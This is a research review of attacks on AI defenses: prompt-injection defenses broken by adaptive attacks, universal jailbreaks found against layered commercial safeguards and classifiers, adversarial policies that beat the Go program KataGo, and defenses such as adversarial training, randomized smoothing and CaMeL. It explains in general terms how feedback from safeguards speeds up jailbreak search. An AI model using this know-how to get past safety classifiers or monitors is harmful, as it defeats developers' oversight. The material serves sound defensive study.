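The competition and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common. Human attackers succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%, but the human result combines the attempts of up to 500 people per scenario, while the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

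The competition also shows how much an attack success rate depends on whether one counts single attempts or repeated ones. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. That is a large improvement per attempt, but an attacker would still succeed after about 250 attempts on average, and a crowd can easily make that many. MELON would therefore be much more useful where failed attempts have consequences, such as a blocked account, than where attackers can keep trying.

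Other defenses did not even lower the share of attempts that succeeded. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% with no defense. Each figure comes from a single scenario, and participants varied in skill and effort. PromptGuard therefore probably didn't make the agent weaker, but there is no sign that it helped.

### What an attacker gains from seeing the weights

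In March 2025, seven months before the study of twelve defenses, Zhan, Fang and colleagues published *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight prompt-injection defenses against an attacker with white-box access to the agent and the defense. The defenses included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of the outside text and further training of the model. The tests used two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and 100 test cases.

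Without a defense, Vicuna followed ordinary injections 56% of the time and Llama 9%. Further training reduced Vicuna's rate to 12%. After Zhan and colleagues tailored a gradient attack to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both models. One detector that had caught 61% of the ordinary injections caught only 1% of the tailored ones aimed at Vicuna and 10% of those aimed at Llama.

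Gradient attacks worked here, although they are generally unreliable on text. The models were small, the attacker had all the weights, and the test covered only the agent's next one or two outputs. These results are therefore weak evidence about a large commercial model whose weights are secret. But they show that ordinary attacks can have a low success rate, such as the 9% against Llama, because they are poorly suited to the model.

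### How big is the gap between static and adaptive tests?

Two groups measured the gap in 2026 with attackers that needed fewer resources. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates prompt injections for whatever agent and defense it faces. The attacker learns only whether each attempt worked and does not know which defense is in place. A language model reviews earlier attempts and writes a new one, six times for each target.

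Even this limited attacker often did much better than AgentDojo's fixed texts. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. Nasr and colleagues reached a much higher 71% against PIGuard, using a search that could make 800 queries and see the detector's confidence score. They also used a different agent model, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of queries and access to the score alone.

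The gap between static and adaptive attacks was small on some models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to only 4.6%. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defense, so a static test would make any defense look excellent. DRIFT is a defense that limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request. Against it, adaptive attacks on the Claude agent succeeded 1.5% of the time, five times the 0.3% rate for static attacks, but still almost always failed.

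Against some weak defenses, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. This happened because Ma and colleagues required the tool's final attack to differ from the known attacks it started with, even when one of those worked best. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so these results are not evidence that a defense resists adaptation.

The user's request also had a large effect on how often attacks succeeded. Some requests specify the action and every detail, such as changing an address to a stated one. Others tell the agent to do whatever it finds on a to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the outside text. A planted task can then look like any other item on the list, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands may miss it. Defenses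 that restrict what the agent may do held up better on such requests. Three of them, including DRIFT, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, reported a larger gap between static and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful static attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

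Those figures overstate what adaptation added. The static rate covers 420 test cases. To save computation, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they picked because the undefended model had already proved vulnerable on them. Even static attacks would probably succeed more often on those 40 than on the full set. A fair comparison would run the static attacks on the same 40 cases.

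Their results also differ somewhat from the earlier ones. On Qwen3-4B, six adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average with no defense, 33.8% with PIGuard and 16.3% with prompt sandwiching. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, therefore cut the attacks' success rate by about half, although the evolutionary search of 2025 had beaten it at least 95% of the time on most models. One of the six attacks was a version of that search limited to 200 queries, and prompt sandwiching reduced its success rate from 57.5% to 27.5%. A simple defense may therefore help against an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries, at least on a small model.

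He and colleagues proposed their own defense, RETA, which trains an agent to check that each action follows from the user's request. It kept the success rate of all six attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. The attacks adjusted to RETA's responses, but all six are general methods, and none was designed around RETA's checks. Several image defenses also passed their designers' own adaptive tests, so the result is promising but needs testing by outside attackers.

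### Do several safeguards work better than one?

Developers of commercial models combine several safeguards, hoping an attack that gets past one will fail at the next. How much this helps depends on what the attacker can learn from a failed attempt.

Suppose two safeguards each stop 99% of attempts and their mistakes are unrelated. An attacker who guesses blindly gets past both about once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker who can see which safeguard stopped each attempt may need only about 200. About 100 attempts should produce a text that passes the first safeguard, and about 100 variations of it should produce one that also passes the second. This assumes that the variations still pass the first safeguard, which they may not.

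The study of twelve defenses tests the effect of stacking defenses. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, so comparing the two models behind the same outer defense shows what that training adds. The table gives the success rate of the evolutionary search and, in brackets, the median number of queries in successful searches.

| Outer defense | Ordinary Llama | MetaSecAlign |
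|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (14) | 96% (37) |
| PromptGuard | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) |
| Protect AI | 94% (22) | 94% (61) |
| Model Armor | 82% (22) | 82% (70) |
| MELON | 95% (13) | 84% (77) |
| PIGuard | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |

The second layer hardly changed the attacker's success rate, except with MELON, where it cut the rate by 11 percentage points. It did make the attacker work two to six times longer, but this meant only a few dozen extra queries, which is little work for an automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues concluded that adding filters does not solve the underlying problem, though it still helps against unsophisticated attackers.

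### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Commercial developers have more data, computing power and staff than most academic designers, and they can watch for repeated attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), are among the best-tested commercial safeguards. They check what users type and what the model answers. Anthropic trained them on examples that language models wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

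Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across most harmful requests in a domain. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found one that got a model protected by an early version of its defense to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. But that version refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use. A revised version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Anthropic opened it to a public challenge for a week in February 2025, and four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

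Its successor, described by Anthropic researchers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. An attacker who needs only one or two answers could succeed without meeting this definition of a break.

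These results are much better than those of the academic filters, but they do not show lasting security. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: two tests with different results

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection:

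- OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- Classifiers watch the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check examines it.
- A fast classifier looks for conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower model that can block the response.
- Automated systems, and sometimes people, review accounts that raise repeated concerns, and OpenAI can suspend or ban them.

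On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the two-stage monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak did not make it less capable. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first. It succeeded on none after OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to it, so the final 0% is the result of a static test.

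AISI adapted its attacks over several rounds of testing, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

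Later in July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported a more favorable result. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, broke known jailbreaks into basic parts, recombined them with a program, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four commercial models. It classed an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find one.

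| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 across all domains, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found, probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI attributes the strength of the two best systems to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. The comparison between the four models is informative because they faced the same attacks under the same conditions. The dollar figures are a less reliable measure of security because they assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and because FAR.AI held some attacks back. On some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

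The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI prepared its techniques in advance and applied the same collection to every model, so its test was largely static. AISI's experts worked on one system and could revise their attacks. OpenAI also gave them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labeled each attempt. Real attackers don't get this information. Such feedback can turn one very hard search into several easier ones, as in the two-safeguard example above.

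The systems may have differed as well. AISI tested versions that OpenAI was still changing before launch. FAR.AI published its results almost three weeks after launch, so the safeguards it faced may already have blocked the jailbreaks AISI had reported. FAR.AI also did not state in its announcement which version of the product it used or whether account bans were active. The two results therefore do not show that OpenAI's later changes would stop AISI, or that an ordinary user could match AISI's result within hours.

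### How long does it take an expert?

When every system eventually fails, the time experts need to break one is a better measure of progress than the success rate of attacks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, "often within hours", seems to be in the same range. But OpenAI gave AISI unusual help with that test, and both the model and its safeguards changed between rounds, so the figure doesn't show whether the earlier trend continued. The time also depends on the domain, because safeguards against biological misuse and against hacking differ in strength. OpenAI's monitors missed a larger share of the cybersecurity cases than of the biology ones.

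OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims for its safeguards to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". It reasons that serious harm in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow quickly and the work would suffer. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker only has to find one, and can reuse it until OpenAI notices and blocks it.

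## Could a superhuman Go program be defended against an opponent trained to beat it?

In Go, the rules settle which moves are legal and who has won, whereas designers of language models must decide which answers are harmful and designers of image classifiers must decide how much of a picture an attacker may change. A Go program can also be far better at its task than any person. If it still loses to an opponent trained to beat it, the cause can't be a vague goal or a lack of general ability.

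Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Connected stones of one color form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, which David Wu released as open source in 2019, became the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches through possible continuations, and each step of that search is called a visit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that without search, the mid-2022 version played like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits per move, it played better than any human.

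KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. This self-play might seem like good preparation for an attack, since every training game had an opponent trying to win. Mathematicians have even proved that idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output but did not use its weights, so their access was close to score access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

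The adversary began with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's. It played against the frozen copy and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they increased the amount of search KataGo used.

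The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by reaching positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. But passing is sometimes the best move, and another adversary learned to win by creating positions where it was.

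When the researchers repeated the training against KataGo with the new rule, this time the adversary found the cyclic attack. It builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds that group with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

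The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the mid-2022 KataGo, without the passing rule, at 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo can need over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Wang and colleagues measured computing in GPU-days, each a day of work by one graphics processor of a standard type. Training the adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days, or 14% of their estimate for training KataGo. A later, higher estimate for KataGo lowers the share to about 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for about half as long, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

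### An opponent that amateurs can beat

The adversary is a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about the level of a beginner after more than 2,300 public games on the KGS Go server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so it must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

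Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those low win rates come from a static attack, in which the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves. Pelrine, who could adjust his play, beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 visits per move.

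### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. The original adversary rarely or never won against the resulting programs, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

#### Training on hand-built positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary still used a ring of stones, in a slightly different form.

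KataGo's developer continued the special training and added more positions. Tseng and colleagues then trained a cyclic adversary against the December 2023 version, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. A second adversary used a new trick, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. KataGo would normally recapture, but the adversary arranges the board so that a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

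KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training data in February 2024. By May, the first adversary's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They started from an earlier adversary, and the extra training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then.

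#### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The hand-built positions covered only known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. They did this for nine rounds, starting from KataGo's mid-2022 version. While training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

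In every round KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. But its training against the first eight adversaries did not carry over to the ninth, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 after the ninth round of defense. All nine adversaries used a ring, and they differed mainly in its size, its position and the stones inside it. The researchers judged that a person who could beat one of these adversaries could almost certainly beat them all.

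Each defense took much less compute than the attack it was meant to stop. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defender benefits from this difference only while the attack stays fixed. The defensive training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The final program was still superhuman, but it lost 66% of its games to the version it had started from.

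Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries outside the nine rounds. These won 81% and 91% of games against the final program at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and their training stopped making progress. KataGo was still vulnerable to the ninth adversary at high levels of search, so someone who had run only the two new attacks might have wrongly concluded that enough search made it nearly secure.

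#### A different kind of network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, which analyze the board by combining information from small patches. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimated that it was superhuman at 65,536 visits.

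The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the only cause, although the researchers allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely face a ring trap if neither side knows how to set one. That would explain why the weakness arose, but not why training on so many examples of it failed to remove it.

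The attack on the transformer also took a relatively large amount of compute. The adversary's additional training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer program, and the adversary had already trained for over 2,200 GPU-days against KataGo.

### What did more search buy, and what did more training buy?

The table gives the adversaries' win rates at two levels of search. The last column compares the compute used to train the adversary with the compute used to train the defender. The adversary's total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

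| Defender | Adversary | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% | Not given (72% at 10 million) | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Two new adversaries | 4% and 5% | Not given | 5% and 9% |
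| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | Not given | 78% | 467% |

More search always helped KataGo, but even 16 times as much never made a successful adversary's win rate negligible. Wang and colleagues studied ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries trained against deeper search learned to force the decisive mistake earlier. On average, that mistake came about six moves before the capture when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and about eight moves before it when KataGo used ten million. In five positions that KataGo had lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move at one billion.

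With unlimited search, a program could evaluate every continuation and never make a mistake. A static Go player that nobody can exploit is therefore possible in principle, but on a full-sized board the search needed is far beyond any computer.

Additional ordinary training did not help. Tseng and colleagues followed the transformer and a small convolutional program through their training. The weakness appeared early, and both programs became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger at Go.

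Training against attacks stopped the known ones and made new ones harder to find. Wang and colleagues noted that their retrained adversary needed more computing for each point of win rate than the original had. They thought that with much more of this training, KataGo might take too much computing to exploit, but neither group reached that point. The later results don't show steady progress towards it. Adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits were 47% against the May 2023 version, 65% against the December 2023 version and 75% against the May 2024 version. These adversaries had different amounts of training, so the figures don't show that KataGo was getting worse either.

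### Failed attacks and other games

An adversary's failure can be hard to interpret because training is unpredictable. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly improved. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the version of KataGo it was trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues believe those adversaries got stuck in training, since the ninth adversary beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. They also tried starting an adversary from a copy of KataGo, but stopped it after it made no progress in 50 million training steps.

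Results on other programs are fewer and less clear. Both groups cite work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. The opponent won 90% of Go games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays at a level between that of a top-300 human and slightly above the best human. Earlier attacks on simulated robots had beaten only programs that performed below human level. For poker and the board game Stratego, researchers have built strong programs with training methods designed to approach unexploitable play. These methods might produce a more robust Go program, but neither group tested them.

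The adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained to beat Go programs also failed on small boards, winning with their characteristic traps only on boards of 11 by 11 or larger. KataGo's developer believes the program has found most of the best opening lines on an 8 by 8 board, which would leave an opponent little to exploit. But the adversaries had played mostly on full-sized boards, so more practice on small ones might have uncovered other weaknesses.

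## Which static defenses have held, and what did they promise?

A few static defenses have kept most of their claimed strength. Two protect image classifiers. Adversarial training trains a network on attacks generated against it as it learns, and randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical proof. Others, such as CaMeL, use ordinary program code to limit what an AI agent can do after it reads hostile text.

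Each defense that has held came with an exact statement of the attacks it was meant to stop. Its designers then either attacked it throughout its development or proved that no such attack could work. All of these defenses make the system measurably worse or slower in ordinary use, and none protects much against attacks outside its stated limits.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues made the attack part of the training goal, which they wrote as

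min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x is a picture with the correct label y, δ is the attacker's change to the picture, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss. In the inner "max", the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer "min", the engineer chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged (E) over all pictures, as small as possible. Suppose a picture has a loss of 0.1 unchanged and 3.0 after the worst allowed change. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the 3.0, rather than the 0.1 that ordinary training is meant to reduce.

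The training loop for CIFAR-10 works like this:

1. Take a batch of labeled pictures.
2. Start each picture at a random point in its perturbation ball and run PGD against the network in its current state, with seven steps of two brightness levels each and a limit of eight.
3. Compute how the loss on the altered pictures, with their correct labels, changes with each weight.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then go back to step 1.

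Step 3 treats the attacker's change as fixed, although the worst change depends on the network's weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the attack finds the true worst case. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training, which suggests the shortcut works in practice.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM attack at the same limit, the networks learned to handle its narrow range of changes but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered pictures.

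The CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, the strongest the researchers tried. Later attacks have lowered accuracy only slightly further, with AutoAttack bringing the released model to about 44%. Many of the defenses that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues attacked had similar or higher claimed accuracy under attack, but fell to almost zero.

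If training fully solved the formula and the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. But PGD may miss the worst change, and the loss stays well above zero, so the defense offers an estimate rather than a guarantee. As far as anyone has found, about 44% of CIFAR-10 test pictures resist changes of up to eight brightness levels. The estimate doesn't extend to larger changes. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after that limit.

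### The best robust classifiers today

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with undefended classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to four on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 categories.

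| Dataset | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best undefended model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017, but the most robust model still misclassifies about one ordinary picture in 16, compared with one in 200 for the best undefended model. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer the undefended model.

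Some of this gap exists because the best undefended models use newer or larger networks. When Bunzel compared robust models only with undefended networks of the same design, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. He took the undefended figures from published papers and model collections, so differences in training and testing may affect the comparison. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

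*MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, has the top score on each dataset. It adds a step to already adversarially trained networks that removes small variations in their internal signals around the average values. The score needs some caution because this step resembles the rounding that made other defenses look stronger than they were. Amini and colleagues wrote an adaptive version of PGD that avoids changing the signals the step affects. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this attack did more damage than ordinary PGD, but the network still did significantly better with the added step than without it.

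The best CIFAR-10 figure without the added step is only a little lower. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images for a network of the same design. The network was trained on 500 million images, most of them generated by another model. Each training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one.

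### How close is this to human performance?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula relating robustness to both. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

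To find out why accuracy was predicted to level off below 100%, three members of the research team labeled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. On average, they got about 64% right. If people labeled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer matched their labels. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, such as a different animal. The rest showed nothing recognizable. Without these 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

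So part of the remaining error comes from the definition of the task, which treats every change within the perturbation ball as harmless. But even on the valid pictures, the network scores about 17 points below people. The human figures are rough because the three participants belonged to the research team and the attacks were designed to fool the network. People might do worse against pictures made to fool them.

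Adversarial training's measured accuracy holds up under adaptive attacks. But an attacker who can keep choosing new pictures can still easily find one the model gets wrong, because about one CIFAR-10 picture in four leads to an error.

### Randomized smoothing

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within the stated threat model can succeed on a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presented a certified defense that works on ImageNet-sized images.

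The defender starts with an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. To label a picture, the defender makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the base classifier on all of them. The final label is the category that comes up most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means heavier noise.

Attackers had beaten earlier randomized defenses by averaging over the random choices. Randomized smoothing uses the average as its defense, returning the most common answer across all possible noise. An attacker has to change that answer, but a small change to the picture can shift how often each answer occurs by only a limited amount.

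Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the leading category, and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The size of a change here is its straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A probability of 0.5 maps to 0, 0.99 to about 2.33, and 0.01 to about −2.33.

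The formula follows from how far an attack shifts the noisy copies. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, every noisy copy also moves by d, which is d/σ standard deviations of the noise. The worst case for the defender is a base classifier whose boundaries are straight and perpendicular to the attacker's change. The leading category's position on the bell curve then falls by d/σ and the runner-up's rises by d/σ, so they meet when d equals R. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no other base classifier does worse, so the defender doesn't need to know anything about the base classifier's boundaries.

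For example, suppose σ is 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Then

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount c, the total distance is c × √150,528, or about 388c. A certified radius of 1.16 allows a change of 1.16 / 388 = 0.003 per value, which is about three quarters of one brightness level out of 255. Attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers can change each value by up to four levels, for a total distance of up to 6.1, more than five times the certified radius. The certificate also covers larger changes to a few values, such as changing a single value from 0 to 1, which has a distance of 1.

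#### What the certificate costs

Noise with σ = 0.5 is very heavy, since its standard deviation is half the full brightness range. The base classifier has to recognize pictures through this noise and makes more mistakes as σ grows, but a smaller σ shrinks the radius.

The defender also can't calculate pA exactly and has to estimate it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to certify it with 99.9% confidence. Even if all the copies receive the same label, this only shows that pA is at least about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ however good the classifier is.

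Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defended classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker who spreads the change evenly across the image can alter each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level.

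Adversarial training gives an estimate of robustness to fairly large changes, while smoothing gives a proof for very small ones. The proof holds against any attack, even by someone with the weights and unlimited computing power, so no later attack can lower a correctly calculated certificate. But it covers only changes within the certified radius, and rotating a picture slightly can change thousands of pixel values by enough to exceed it. Real attackers may not keep to such small changes.

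### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

A certificate like this requires a measure of distance between inputs, and emails and web pages have no natural one. Some designers of defenses for AI agents have instead tried to prove that an agent will not take certain actions, whatever it reads.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads outside material, such as emails and files, and extracts the information the program needs, but can't use tools. Ordinary code runs the program. Before each tool call, the code checks where every value came from and applies rules people wrote in advance.

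Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The first model writes a program that opens the file, gets the amount and the recipient, and makes the payment. If an attacker has planted instructions in the bill to send the user's emails to a stranger, the agent doesn't send them, because the model that reads the bill can't send emails and the program has no step that does. Rewording the planted instructions wouldn't change this.

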